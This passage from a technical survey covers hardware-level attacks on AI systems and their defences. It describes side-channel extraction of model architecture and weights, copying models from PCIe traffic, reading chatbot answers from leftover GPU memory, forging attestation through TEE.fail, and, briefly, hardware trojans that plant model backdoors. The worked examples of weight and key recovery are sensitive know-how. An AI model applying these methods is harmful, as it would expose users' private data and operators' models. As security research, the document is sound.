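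Choosing where to run the check is harder. If it runs on the compromised host, the attacker can make it report the expected result. The attacker can also restore the correct weights shortly before each check, unless the timing is unpredictable. Eclypsium also lists the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and adapters (small sets of extra weights for a particular task) among the things an attacker could change in memory. A fingerprint of the main weights would not reveal changes to either of these, or to the code that does the arithmetic, as in the GPUBreach attack on NVIDIA's cuBLAS library.

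Stojaczyk and Tinoco, whose company Stealthium sells GPU monitoring software, trace each program that starts on the GPU back to the code that launched it. They are also developing a way to detect changed weights and identify the code responsible. These methods suit attacks like the one they staged, in which a software module edited the weights. A DPU that writes directly to memory launches no program on the GPU, so the first method would probably miss it. The second might still detect the changed weights, but no code on the host would be responsible for them.

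## Reading a model from power use, radio emissions and leftover memory

An attacker can sometimes copy a model, or read what its users write, without breaking into the software that runs it. Researchers have recovered one model's design and some of another's weights from the radio emissions of the chips that ran them. Others have copied whole models from the data passing between CPU and GPU, and read a chatbot's answers from uncleared GPU memory. These are all laboratory results, mostly on small models and cheap devices.

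### Why a chip gives away its data

A chip represents bits as high and low voltages on wires. When a bit changes, transistors switch and a small current charges or discharges the wire. Changing eight bits takes more current than changing one, so power use depends slightly on the data. A changing current also produces an electromagnetic field, which a small probe held near the chip can pick up.

Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, predicted this signal in two simple ways. One was to count the ones in a number's binary form, which works well for data travelling between parts of a chip. The other was to count the bits that change when one number replaces another in the same place. Attackers used similar methods on smartcards in the 1990s to recover cryptographic keys. The use of electromagnetic leaks dates back to the Second World War, according to *CNN architecture extraction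 on edge GPU* (2024).

Leftover data has a simpler cause. Memory keeps its contents until something overwrites them, and clearing it takes time.

### What the secrets are worth

A model's architecture is the number, types and sizes of its layers and how they connect. A competitor who learns the architecture can skip some of the design work, but still has to collect data and train the model.

Someone who has both a model's architecture and its weights has a working copy. *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) puts the cost of a full training run at $400,000 or more, while *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) puts it at up to tens of millions of dollars. A thief can also experiment on the copy in private to find inputs that fool the original.

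Users' prompts and answers may contain medical, legal or business secrets, even when the model itself is public. Anyone can download the weights of an open model such as Meta's Llama, so the only things left to steal are the users' data and any private changes to the model.

### Recovering a model's architecture

The Edge TPU is a small Google accelerator for devices such as cameras. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *TPUXtract*, attacked one on a development board. They removed the fan and heat sink, scanned the chip's emissions with a probe and left the probe where the signal was strongest. Google publishes little about the chip's internals, so the researchers had to work out even its clock speed, 500 megahertz, from those emissions.

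Each kind of layer produces its own pattern of emissions. The researchers counted 5,528 plausible settings for one layer, which makes about 30 million combinations for two layers, far too many to record in advance. TPUXtract therefore recovers one layer at a time. It runs every candidate for the first layer on the same device, compares the emissions with those of the victim's model and keeps the best match. It then adds each candidate for the second layer to that match and repeats the comparison.

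On 18 image-processing models, TPUXtract recovered 99.91 percent of the settings on average. In one of them, MobileNet V2, it got a single setting wrong out of 308, finding 963 nodes in a layer that had 965. Each layer took about three hours, so the largest model, with 242 layers, would take about a month.

The attacker needs physical access to the device and must be able to run other models on it. Some layers combine the outputs of two earlier layers, and the emissions do not show which two. For layers that add the outputs together, the researchers identified the two by setting the weights of earlier layers to zero, but a real attacker would need another technique to zero those weights. For layers that join the outputs end to end, the attacker has to guess. TPUXtract does not recover any weights. The researchers reported the problem to Google, which had helped fund their work.

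### How noisy measurements reveal one weight

Recovering a weight requires many more measurements. Suppose a chip multiplies known inputs by a secret weight, which the attacker knows is 3, 5 or 9. The attacker can work out the product for each guess and count the ones in its binary form. If the input is 5, a weight of 3 gives 15, or 1111, which has four ones. A weight of 5 gives 25, or 11001, which has three.

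Suppose also that each one adds 1 unit to the signal, on top of a steady background of 50 units. The rest of the chip adds random noise that typically shifts a measurement by 10 units up or down, so a single measurement is almost useless. Averaging helps because random errors tend to cancel out. Averaging N measurements of the same input divides the noise by √N, so 10,000 measurements reduce it from 10 units to 0.1.

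| Known input | Ones if the weight is 3 | Ones if it is 5 | Ones if it is 9 | Average signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 52.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 51.9 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 54.0 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 53.1 |

The attacker then calculates the correlation between each column of predictions and the average signal. Correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation is 0.995 for a weight of 3, 0.42 for 9 and −0.08 for 5, so the weight is 3. The background does not affect the correlation because it is the same in every row.

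A weight of 6 would fit equally well, because doubling a binary number only moves its digits one place to the left. Later steps usually settle such ties, since the chip adds each product to a running total:

s_j = s_(j−1) + w_j × x_j.

Here x_j is an input, w_j is its weight and s_j is the total so far. An attacker who has found the earlier weights knows s_(j−1) and only has to guess w_j. This makes the attack feasible, because guessing all the weights in a sum at once would involve far too many combinations.

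### Recovering weights

Horvath and colleagues used this method in BarraCUDA on two NVIDIA Jetson boards, small computers with built-in GPUs for products such as cameras and drones. They assumed the attacker has the device, knows the model's architecture and can record the emissions while the device processes known inputs. The attacker also needs an identical board to learn when each weight affects the signal.

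The researchers targeted EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition model that they filled with random weights. On the older Jetson Nano, they recovered 9,564 parameters (weights, plus the constants called biases that a layer adds to its results) from the first two layers. This required up to 20 million recordings, which took ten days to collect and another day or two to line up. Calculating each parameter then took about six minutes.

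On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, the researchers needed at most 3 million recordings but recovered only 316 weights, all from the first layer. This GPU multiplies four 8-bit weights by four inputs in one step and adds the results. In deeper layers, the attacker would therefore have to test about 4.3 billion combinations of four weights instead of 256 values for a single weight. Choosing inputs that make three of the four products zero would avoid this, but the researchers had not shown that it works in deeper layers.

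EfficientNet-B0 has about five million parameters. At six minutes per parameter, one GPU would take 57 years to calculate them all, and a thousand GPUs would take about three weeks. The researchers concluded that they lacked the resources for a full extraction but that a well-funded company or state would have them. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and recommended that users follow its guidelines on preventing physical access and information leaks.

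A thief with access to the PCIe link between CPU and GPU can read a model's weights as they travel over it, without having to infer them statistically. Zhu and colleagues designed the Hermes attack for cases where a company installs its private model on a customer's premises and charges a licence fee. The customer has physical access to the machine and may want to keep the model without paying.

The customer places a PCIe analyser, a debugging device, between the host and the GPU. It records millions of packets, of which only 1 to 2 percent are useful, and some arrive out of order. NVIDIA does not publish the format of its GPU commands, so the researchers first ran known models to learn which commands and GPU programs belonged to each type of layer. They could then rebuild an unknown model from the traffic recorded while it processed a single image.

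Zhu and colleagues tested three image-recognition models on three consumer GPUs and rebuilt each model in 5 to 17 minutes. Every copy had the same accuracy as its original on 10,000 test images. The largest model had only 15 million parameters. The analyser could store 4 gigabytes of traffic in each direction, and a larger model of about 500 megabytes produced slightly more than that because the packets contain a lot of other data. Other analysers can store 64 gigabytes. The recording must also capture the host loading the weights, so a thief might have to wait for a long-running service to restart.

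### Recovering what users write

GPU programs keep numbers they need repeatedly in small areas of fast memory, often called local memory, next to the arithmetic units. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) found in *LeftoverLocals* that some GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm did not clear this memory between programs. Another user's program could then copy the leftover data with only ordinary permission to use the GPU.

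On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a desktop card, each copy contained about 5.5 megabytes. This came to 181 megabytes per query over the 33 layers of a language model with seven billion weights. The leftover data included enough weights to identify the model, and an attacker could then download the complete weights if the model was public.

The attacker can work out the answer from the model's last layer, which calculates

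z = Wh.

Here h is the hidden state, a list of numbers that summarizes the text so far, and W is a table with one row for each token the model knows. The result z contains a score for every possible next token. In the experiment, W took up 128 megabytes, too much for local memory, but the attacker could download it because the model was public. The hidden state took up four kilobytes, so all of it fitted in local memory. The attacker copied h, multiplied it by W and got the same token as the victim. Repeating this for each token reproduced the victim's answer, with a few missing, repeated or wrong words.

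The demonstration was somewhat artificial because the researchers replaced the multiplication code in llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models, with a version that kept the whole hidden state in local memory. They believed a more complicated attack would work without this change. The attack worked between containers on a shared machine, but on phones the researchers could not keep the spying app running in the background while the victim's app was in use. They thought many cloud services were probably safe because these give each customer a whole GPU or a separate part of one, but they had no conclusive evidence.

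By February 2024, Qualcomm had released a patch for some devices and AMD was still considering what to do. Apple had fixed its A17 and M3 chips, but its M2 MacBook Air still seemed vulnerable when the researchers retested it in January. Imagination issued a fix after Google found that some Imagination GPUs leaked too. NVIDIA said its GPUs were not affected, perhaps because earlier researchers had found similar leaks in them.

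An attacker can also estimate the hidden state from radio emissions. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, held a probe near the processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, running a Llama model with one billion weights. They made 120,750 recordings of the model producing 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" and "HIV", and trained a neural network to recognise the words. It correctly identified 97.2 percent of them in new recordings.

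The researchers also trained a network to estimate h itself, then multiplied the estimate by the public table W to rank the possible tokens. For words not in the training recordings, the correct token was among the top 100 of about 128,000 in 67 percent of cases. That narrows the choice a great deal but is not enough to recover the exact text. They could also recover the general meaning of some prompts from h.

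The main set of recordings used a single prompt that told the model to say "hello" and then the chosen word. The researchers also fixed the processor's speed, and a signal from the board marked the part of each recording to study. A real attacker would have to find that part without the signal, in an ordinary conversation. The Raspberry Pi ran the model on its CPU, so the experiment does not show that an AI accelerator would leak words as clearly.

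### How far the results carry over to the largest models

The number of weights is the main obstacle. At BarraCUDA's rate of six minutes per weight, extracting a model with 200 billion weights would take one GPU about 2.3 million years, and a million GPUs more than two years. The attacker would also have to record signals from every GPU that holds part of the model. Horvath and colleagues expected large GPUs to require several probes each, because their work is spread over many more processing units. The Jetson Nano has one unit and the Orin Nano has eight, while an H100 has more than a hundred.

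The attacker also has to know the inputs. Anyone can send prompts to a public chatbot, but the server usually processes them together with other people's prompts, which the attacker cannot see. Data centres are also much better guarded than a wall-mounted camera.

Some of these obstacles are shrinking. BarraCUDA targeted a GPU's general-purpose units, but large models run mostly on Tensor Cores, which are specialised for matrix arithmetic. Tensor Cores do more calculations at once, which makes each calculation harder to pick out. In Kraken, Horvath and colleagues recovered weights from the Tensor Cores of a Jetson Orin Nano. They predicted the combined energy use of the 32 threads that a GPU runs as a group, rather than the energy use of a single thread. They also combined several intermediate results that depend on the same weight, so they needed fewer recordings.

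Kraken also reports detecting emissions from an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop card, through glass from 100 centimetres away while the card ran a language model. It uses them to study leaks related to the model's weights and the number of tokens generated. The paper describes this part of the work as exploratory, and detecting a leak at that distance is much easier than copying a model.

A company's private changes to a public model are a more realistic target than a whole large model. Many companies adapt open models with a method called LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Like a ROME edit, a LoRA change is built from pairs of lists. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, eight pairs contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full table. If each number takes six minutes, 100 GPUs could calculate them all in under three days.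 This estimate covers only one of a model's many tables, and it assumes that the operator keeps the extra weights separate and that the method works as well on a large GPU as on a Jetson.

An attacker can learn a large model's architecture from much less data. *Energon* (2025) infers the architecture of transformers, the type of model behind most chatbots, from a GPU's power draw and temperature. The researchers reported the weakness to NVIDIA. They found few published side-channel experiments on the company's newer GPUs.

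In a data centre, users' data may be at greater risk than the model's weights, because an attacker can sometimes spy on it by renting part of the same GPU. *SparLeak* (2026) exploits sparse attention, a technique that saves time by having the model use only some of the earlier tokens. The choice of tokens depends on the text, so the pattern of memory use can reveal features of a user's question and some of the tokens in the answer. But these attacks depend on conditions that a busy service may not meet. For example, Nazaraliyev and colleagues estimated prompt lengths on a shared GPU using a model with one billion weights, and assumed that it handled one request at a time.

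None of these experiments recovered the weights of a leading model from its emissions. A thief would do better to break into the host, or to take over the GPU with an attack like GPUBreach, which read weights directly from a running server.

### Defences and what they cost

Masking hides a secret number by splitting it at random into parts that don't reveal it individually. A chip might replace a weight of 3 with 10 and −7 for one calculation, and with −2 and 5 for the next. It calculates with each part separately and adds the results. This roughly doubles the arithmetic for a simple multiplication, and other operations are harder to split. According to *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025), effective masking of a neural network requires custom hardware. Another defence is to shuffle the order of the calculations, but this works poorly on GPUs and TPUs, which do many calculations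 at once.

Kurian and colleagues therefore designed a defence for existing Edge TPUs. They train several versions of a layer that work equally well but have different weights. The device picks one at random for each input, so the emissions vary much more between recordings. To protect the first two layers of an EfficientNet model, they trained three versions of each. Training took 2.7 times as long, and processing an image took 62 milliseconds instead of 19.5. Accuracy fell from 87.4 to 87.1 percent.

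The researchers measured the remaining leak with a standard test that compares recordings of one fixed input with recordings of random inputs:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂).

The two groups have average signals m₁ and m₂, variances v₁ and v₂ (how widely the signals vary) and n₁ and n₂ recordings. Engineers usually treat a score above 4.5 as evidence of a leak. The defence lowered the highest scores in the two EfficientNet layers by 71 and 49 percent. In a small network for reading handwritten digits, using eight very different versions brought most of the second layer's scores below 4.5, but the first layer's scores still reached 42. The defence protects only weights, and the first layer's signal depends strongly on the user's input.

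The score grows with the square root of the number of recordings, so a score below 4.5 does not prove that a model is safe. The digit test used 20,000 recordings. A layer that scored 4.5 in that test would score about 10 with 100,000 recordings, and BarraCUDA used up to 20 million.

Software can also make each guess harder. Horvath and colleagues suggest starting the running total from the layer's secret bias instead of zero. With 16-bit numbers, the attacker would then have to guess the bias and the first weight together, which raises the number of combinations from about 65,000 to more than four billion.

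A more complete remedy for leftover memory is for the GPU to clear its local memory after each program. Sorensen and Khlaaf expected this to slow the GPU somewhat, but NVIDIA and Intel GPUs already seemed to do it, so the slowdown is evidently tolerable. The memory also has to be cleared before another program can run. One driver for AMD cards used a separate GPU program to clear it, and a spying program could run just before that one.

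Encrypting the PCIe link, as NVIDIA's H100 does in its confidential computing mode, stops the Hermes attack. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, cites a reported slowdown of 4 to 8 percent for that mode. Most tests used models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, so the slowdown for larger models is less certain. The chip's own emissions can still leak information about the weights, because the chip calculates with them unencrypted.

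## Confidential computing on GPUs and the TEE.fail attack

Encrypting the PCIe link is one part of confidential computing, which should let a customer run a model on someone else's GPU without the operator seeing the model or the data. It relies on trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected areas that even the machine's operating system cannot read. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment costing less than $1,000, they passed NVIDIA's security check while running work with no protection. The attacker has to open the server, and Intel and AMD say they do not promise that their products will stop that. Their position is reasonable if the customer trusts whoever guards the machine, but many customers use TEEs because they do not trust the operator.

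### What the customer is promised

Encryption in storage and on networks does not protect data while a processor is using it. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, presents confidential computing as a way to provide that protection. A hospital could then analyse patient records on a rented GPU, or a company could run a valuable model in a customer's building. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* page, people already use trusted execution environments (TEEs) to train private AI models, protect encrypted chats and carry out confidential cryptocurrency transactions.

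A TEE has to do two things, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls isolation and remote attestation. Isolation keeps other programs and the operator out. Attestation gives a distant customer signed evidence that isolation is switched on. The customer needs this evidence because an ordinary machine could look the same as a protected one over a network.

### NVIDIA's design, step by step

The process starts on the CPU, which needs Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP or Arm's equivalent to run a confidential virtual machine. The CPU creates a temporary key for the virtual machine and uses it to encrypt everything the machine writes to its private memory. The host's hypervisor can still start and stop the virtual machine, but it can read that memory only in encrypted form.

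The GPU then checks the signatures on its own firmware and sets up a firewall on its PCIe connection. The firewall blocks the host from a protected region of GPU memory and from most of the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading all 4.2 million positions in an H100's register space. About 8 percent returned a value other than zero or an error code in normal mode, compared with 1,042 positions, or about 0.02 percent, in protected mode. NVIDIA has not published what all of these 1,042 positions do, and the researchers asked it to explain why they need to stay readable.

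Next, the NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine and a small processor on the GPU establish a shared secret and derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange data through an unprotected area called a bounce buffer. The virtual machine encrypts a prompt and puts it there. The GPU copies it, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it inside the protected region. Answers return the same way. *EnclaveX* (2026) identifies the encryption as AES-256-GCM, which hides the content and detects changes. Both sides also count their messages, so an attacker cannot resend a recorded one.

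A program in the virtual machine now has to verify the GPU. Each GPU contains a unique secret key from the factory, which it uses to certify a second key. It uses the second key to sign an attestation report containing fingerprints of its firmware and settings. The program checks that the certificates trace back to NVIDIA, queries NVIDIA to see whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the fingerprints with NVIDIA's list of correct values. The CPU signs a separate report about the virtual machine and the software it started with.

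The customer can now release the model's key. Until this point, the weights have been stored encrypted on the operator's disks, and the customer has kept the key elsewhere. The customer's key server checks both reports and sends the key over a connection that ends inside the virtual machine, which decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs similarly release their session keys only after the whole chain of checks succeeds, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). A customer who sends the model's key to the wrong machine cannot take it back, so the security of the arrangement depends on the reports being true.

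### Which memory is encrypted

| Location of the data | Protection with H100 GPUs |
|---|---|
| CPU memory | Encryption, but without full protection against physical attacks |
| PCIe link | Encryption and a check for changes |
| GPU memory (HBM) | A firewall, but no encryption |
| NVLink between GPUs | No encryption |

The H100 keeps weights and prompts unencrypted in its HBM, which avoids any slowdown from encrypting memory. NVIDIA's design assumes that an attacker cannot reach the memory's wires, and Gu and colleagues note that opening the package to probe them would probably destroy the chip. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *SoK: Analysis of Accelerator TEE Designs* (2026), likewise rate the physical threat to HBM as minimal, but they consider GDDR memory much more exposed.

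Sources differ on what Blackwell encrypts. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that it encrypts both HBM and NVLink, but its researchers could not yet rent a Blackwell GPU with confidential computing enabled. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes encryption for PCIe and NVLink. It says that data in GPU memory is protected, but not that it is encrypted. The evidence is therefore stronger for NVLink encryption than for HBM encryption.

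On the H100, the confidentiality of data passing between GPUs depends on attackers lacking the right equipment. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asked whether a physical attacker could read NVLink traffic. A respondent confirmed that this was possible but said a suitable analyser might be hard to obtain because NVLink is proprietary. That may be true, but people also once thought that attackers couldn't get the equipment to read a server's memory bus.

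Encrypted PCIe traffic still reveals a little information. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU but leaves their headers readable. Someone who controls the host can follow the progress of commands and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of them. The duration of a transfer can also reveal its size. These leaks do not expose the weights or prompts themselves. The researchers reported the leaks to NVIDIA.

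### How TEE.fail reads encrypted memory

TEE.fail attacks the CPU's memory rather than the GPU. Chuang, Seto and colleagues placed an interposer, a small circuit that copies electrical signals, on the wires between the processor and a module of DDR5, the current type of server memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. Their paper, *Poster: TEE.fail*, reports that they built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand equipment, using tweezers and simple soldering irons.

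The attacker also needs control of the operating system. A server's operator already has this control, and a TEE is supposed to protect data even from an attacker who has it. The researchers needed it because their device could watch only one of the server's 16 memory channels. They changed the kernel to put the data they wanted on that channel. They also forced the processor to fetch the data from memory instead of its internal cache, and controlled when the protected program ran so that they could record at the right moments.

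All of this gave them only encrypted data. But Intel's memory encryption is deterministic, which means that the same input always gives the same output:

C = E(key, address, value).

If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the encrypted result is the same both times. Suppose a program writes four values to one address and the attacker sees 5E, C8, 5E and 3F on the wires. The attacker cannot decrypt any of them but knows that the first and third values written were equal. If the attacker can also work out what the program was writing at some of those times, they can build a dictionary that matches encrypted values to the original values.

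A dictionary like this can reveal a signing key. To sign a report, a program picks a secret number k and multiplies a public starting value by it. It processes k a few bits at a time, fetching one entry from a table of precomputed results for each group. Careful programmers make every fetch take the same time so that timing doesn't reveal which entry was chosen, but the encrypted copy of the entry still differs depending on the choice.

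Suppose the program handles two bits at a time and the attacker has built this dictionary:

| Bits of k | Encrypted entry |
|---|---|
| 00 | 5E |
| 01 | 3F |
| 10 | C8 |
| 11 | 71 |

If C8, 3F, C8 and 71 now appear on the wires, the bits are 10, 01, 10 and 11. The secret number is therefore 10011011 in binary, or 155.

The program uses k for only one signature, but k leads to the permanent key d. In the usual signature method, the two are related by

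s = (h + r × d) / k, so that d = (s × k − h) / r.

Here h is a fingerprint of the message, while r and s make up the signature, which anyone can see. If h is 10, r is 50, s is 2 and k is 155, then d is (310 − 10) / 50, or 6. Real signatures use enormous numbers and keep only remainders after division by a large prime, but the same rearrangement works. Chuang and colleagues obtained Intel's key by watching only one signing operation.

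Intel could have avoided repeated ciphertexts by mixing a fresh number into each write, as it did in an earlier TEE for personal computers. But the processor has to store these numbers, and the earlier TEE supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory, while the server version supports a terabyte. In a traditional layout that Wang and colleagues describe, each 64-byte block of data needs an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte code for detecting changes. A terabyte of data would therefore need another 250 gigabytes of memory, and the processor would have to read and update the counters and codes constantly.

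### How a forged CPU report defeats the GPU check

Intel certifies a long-term key in each processor. That key certifies an attestation key, which signs the reports customers see. Both of Intel's TEEs, TDX and the older SGX, depend on this chain. Chuang and colleagues extracted the long-term key from a machine that Intel's own system rated as fully trusted and up to date. With it they could certify new attestation keys and sign any report, even for other computers. A customer would see valid signatures leading back to Intel and a statement that the work was running in a confidential virtual machine, even if it was running in an ordinary one that the operator could read.

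The researchers took a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer and presented it as coming from their own, without breaking any NVIDIA key. This worked because a GPU's report proves that a real NVIDIA GPU is in protected mode somewhere, but not that the same GPU will receive the customer's data. The software in the virtual machine is supposed to ensure that, since it requests the report, agrees on keys with the GPU and sends it the work. The customer trusts that software only because the CPU's own report attests to it. If the CPU's report is forged, the software can fetch a report from one GPU and send the data to another with no protection.

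The team tried this on two applications built with dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running containers under TDX. One hosts programming notebooks and the other is a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE. An operator who did this could read every prompt and copy a private model as soon as the customer's key server released the model's key.

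TEE.fail shows that the GPU's part of attestation provides little assurance if the CPU is compromised. That part is therefore less independent than NVIDIA suggests when it describes attestation as "independent confirmation that systems are authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended".

The researchers also attacked AMD's Zen 5 server processors. AMD had added a feature that hides a virtual machine's encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but a device attached to the memory wires can still read it. The researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. These keys belonged to an application, so the result is narrower than the one against Intel, where the stolen key was used to certify whole machines.

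### WireTap, Battering RAM and an attack without hardware

Two related attacks became public shortly before TEE.fail. One was WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, which Intel (2025) describes as a passive attack that built a dictionary of encrypted values in the same way. Many of the same researchers worked on its successor, TEE.fail.

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, is an active attack. Its interposer interferes with the address signals so that two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which is called aliasing. An ordinary address can then reach the same memory as a protected one, even though the processor treats them as separate. The attackers used this to read and write memory that SGX was meant to protect. Processors can check for aliases at startup, but *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a low-cost DDR4 interposer that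 evaded such a check.

| Attack | Memory | Method | Intel processors affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Watches encrypted data | Third-generation Xeon |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | Third-generation Xeon |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Watches encrypted data | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 |

The processors in the table come from Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) notice. TEE.fail worked on current machines with the latest updates, so operators could not solve the problem by replacing servers that used the older DDR4 standard.

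*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reports an attack that uses only software, so AMD cannot dismiss it for the reason it gives for TEE.fail. The researchers ran their own code on the security processor inside AMD's Milan server chips by exploiting a flaw in how it decrypts firmware. A second flaw then gave them the secret from which the chip derives its attestation key. Milan is an older generation, and the result does not show that newer AMD chips have the same flaws.

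### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel says its position has not changed since 2021, when it published the limits of this kind of memory encryption. The encryption gives limited confidentiality against someone with physical access and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel therefore did not plan to register WireTap and Battering RAM as security flaws. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, because its technical paper already excludes physical attacks.

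Both companies disclosed these limits, as Chuang and colleagues acknowledge, but other descriptions of confidential computing promise more. In a white paper for NVIDIA, Nertney lists securing the connections to memory as one of the steps and describes protecting data "even from a 'super user' with direct access to the memory". That phrase may refer only to access through software. However, Gu and colleagues list physical access to the host among attackers' assumed abilities, and exclude only more sophisticated methods such as opening the chip's package. Customers could hardly be expected to read the promise more narrowly than these researchers did.

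How much this matters depends on who runs the machine. *Confidential LLM Inference* names Microsoft's Azure and Google's cloud as the places where customers could use confidential H100s in production in 2025. Such companies guard their buildings, so excluding physical attacks is sensible for a customer who worries mainly about an intruder or a dishonest administrator working remotely. It is less reassuring for a customer who fears that the provider itself might copy the data, perhaps under a government order, because the provider can open its own servers at any time.

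Some cryptocurrency networks let anyone join with a server at home, as long as it presents a valid attestation. BuilderNet, which helps assemble blocks for Ethereum, uses TDX so that its users do not have to trust these operators. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of users without being noticed. Another network, Secret, shares a single master key among all the computers that verify its transactions. The researchers obtained that key from one machine, which exposed the confidential data of the entire network. The main threat to services like these is the operator's physical access, so a TEE whose threat model excludes physical attacks cannot provide the protection they need.

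A company that installs its private model on a customer's premises is in the same position. Encrypting the PCIe link stops the Hermes attack, but the customer could put an interposer on the memory wires instead.

In their notices, neither Intel nor AMD mentions any use of these attacks outside research. This is weak evidence of safety, because an interposer that only records memory traffic doesn't change the software, and a remote customer would have no way to detect it.

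### Weaknesses across accelerator TEEs

NVIDIA's dependence on the CPU is typical. Wang and colleagues analysed 51 accelerator TEE designs, most of them academic, and found that 42 rely heavily on a TEE in the CPU. When the CPU's attestation service also relays the evidence about the accelerator, users have to trust the CPU's maker completely.

They also found that missing memory encryption exposes 30 of the 51 designs to attacks, and concluded that designers underestimate physical attackers. Of the 44 accelerator devices on which researchers had built these TEEs, 34 had no attestation, so they could not prove their identity. Only NVIDIA, Huawei and Graphcore had complete attestation systems on specific accelerators. These figures describe the hardware used in research and do not represent what data centres use today, since the 44 devices include gaming cards more than ten years old.

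Encrypting an accelerator's memory can slow the accelerator down. A CPU typically reads memory in blocks of 64 bytes, while an accelerator reads thousands or millions of bytes at a time, so the two have to convert and recheck data when they exchange it. In simulations of an NPU running language models with 1.1 to 9 billion weights, Wang and colleagues found that converting and rechecking added 48 to 73 percent to the time before the first token and 40 to 45 percent to the time to generate the remaining tokens. The delays might be shorter on a real chip, but the result helps explain why NVIDIA left the H100's HBM unencrypted.

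The protected virtual machine must also contain the GPU's driver. NVIDIA's open-source driver has about 1.4 million lines of code, of which fewer than 10,000 are for confidential computing. A bug anywhere in the rest could let an attacker into the virtual machine, and GPUBreach has shown that NVIDIA's driver contains exploitable bugs.

Some designs do not require trust in the CPU. In Huawei's GuardAIn, the model owner and the data owner each check the accelerator's attestation and then agree on keys directly with it, and the host handles only encrypted material. A forged CPU report would not help an attacker here, but security would then depend on the accelerator protecting its own keys from every attack.

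### What the companies have changed

Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot fix the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors have an optional mode that detects altered memory, which Intel says adds protection against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM. The mode would not stop TEE.fail from reading memory traffic, because its passive interposer does not alter memory.

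Intel also suggests that, during attestation, operators identify the certificates of the machines they control. A customer could then accept only processors that a trusted cloud company vouches for. A key stolen from a server in someone's home would not belong to an approved processor, so the customer would reject forged reports signed with it. Several cryptocurrency networks are adopting similar lists of approved machines, or checks that a machine is in a secure data centre. Both measures require trust in an operator, which these networks were meant to avoid.

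A new industry standard called TDISP lets an approved device exchange data with a confidential virtual machine without a bounce buffer. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA have begun to support it, NVIDIA with its B200. TDISP should make confidential computing faster, but the customer still relies on the CPU's report to learn how the device is connected, and an attacker with a stolen key can forge that report. VentureBeat describes NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, as extending encryption across a whole rack of servers. This closes the gap in NVLink, a gap that TEE.fail did not use. VentureBeat also cites a survey in which 84 percent of respondents reported difficulty validating attestation, so some customers may not be getting the full benefit of the existing checks.

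### What confidential computing still protects against

Confidential computing remains useful against attackers without physical access to the machine. An attacker who escapes from a container and becomes root on the host can normally read every customer's data, but sees only encrypted memory for customers who use confidential virtual machines. Network cards and other devices cannot read a confidential virtual machine's private memory either. This should block the route Eclypsium used to change a model's weights from a DPU, as long as the weights stay in private memory or on the GPU. The GPU also erases its protected memory and deletes its session keys before the host can see that memory again, so the next customer should find no leftover data.

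Confidential computing cannot keep a service running, because the operator can always switch the machine off, and NVIDIA's design does not try to prevent this. It also does not protect against flaws in the customer's own software. An attacker who breaks into the program that serves the model, as Wiz did with NVIDIA's Triton, is inside the protected area and can read the prompts and weights unencrypted, even though the attestation report would still be correct.

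## Chips altered or faked before delivery

An attestation report can show that a customer's work is running on a genuine GPU with the right firmware, but not that the GPU's circuits match the original design, because a chip with a hidden change can still hold a valid key. Researchers have shown in laboratories and simulations that such a change, called a hardware trojan, could plant a backdoor in an AI model or slowly ruin its accuracy. Nobody has publicly confirmed finding a trojan in a commercial AI chip. Criminals do sell counterfeit hardware, although most documented cases involve gaming cards and network equipment.

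### Who handles a chip before it is sold

Engineers first describe a chip in a language much like a programming language. The design blocks they license from other firms often arrive encrypted. Design software turns the description into logic gates and then into a layout, a plan of every transistor and wire. The layout is mostly made of standard cells, small premade circuits that each do one simple job, such as inverting a bit. The foundry makes the chip from the layout, and the finished chip then goes to the packaging company.

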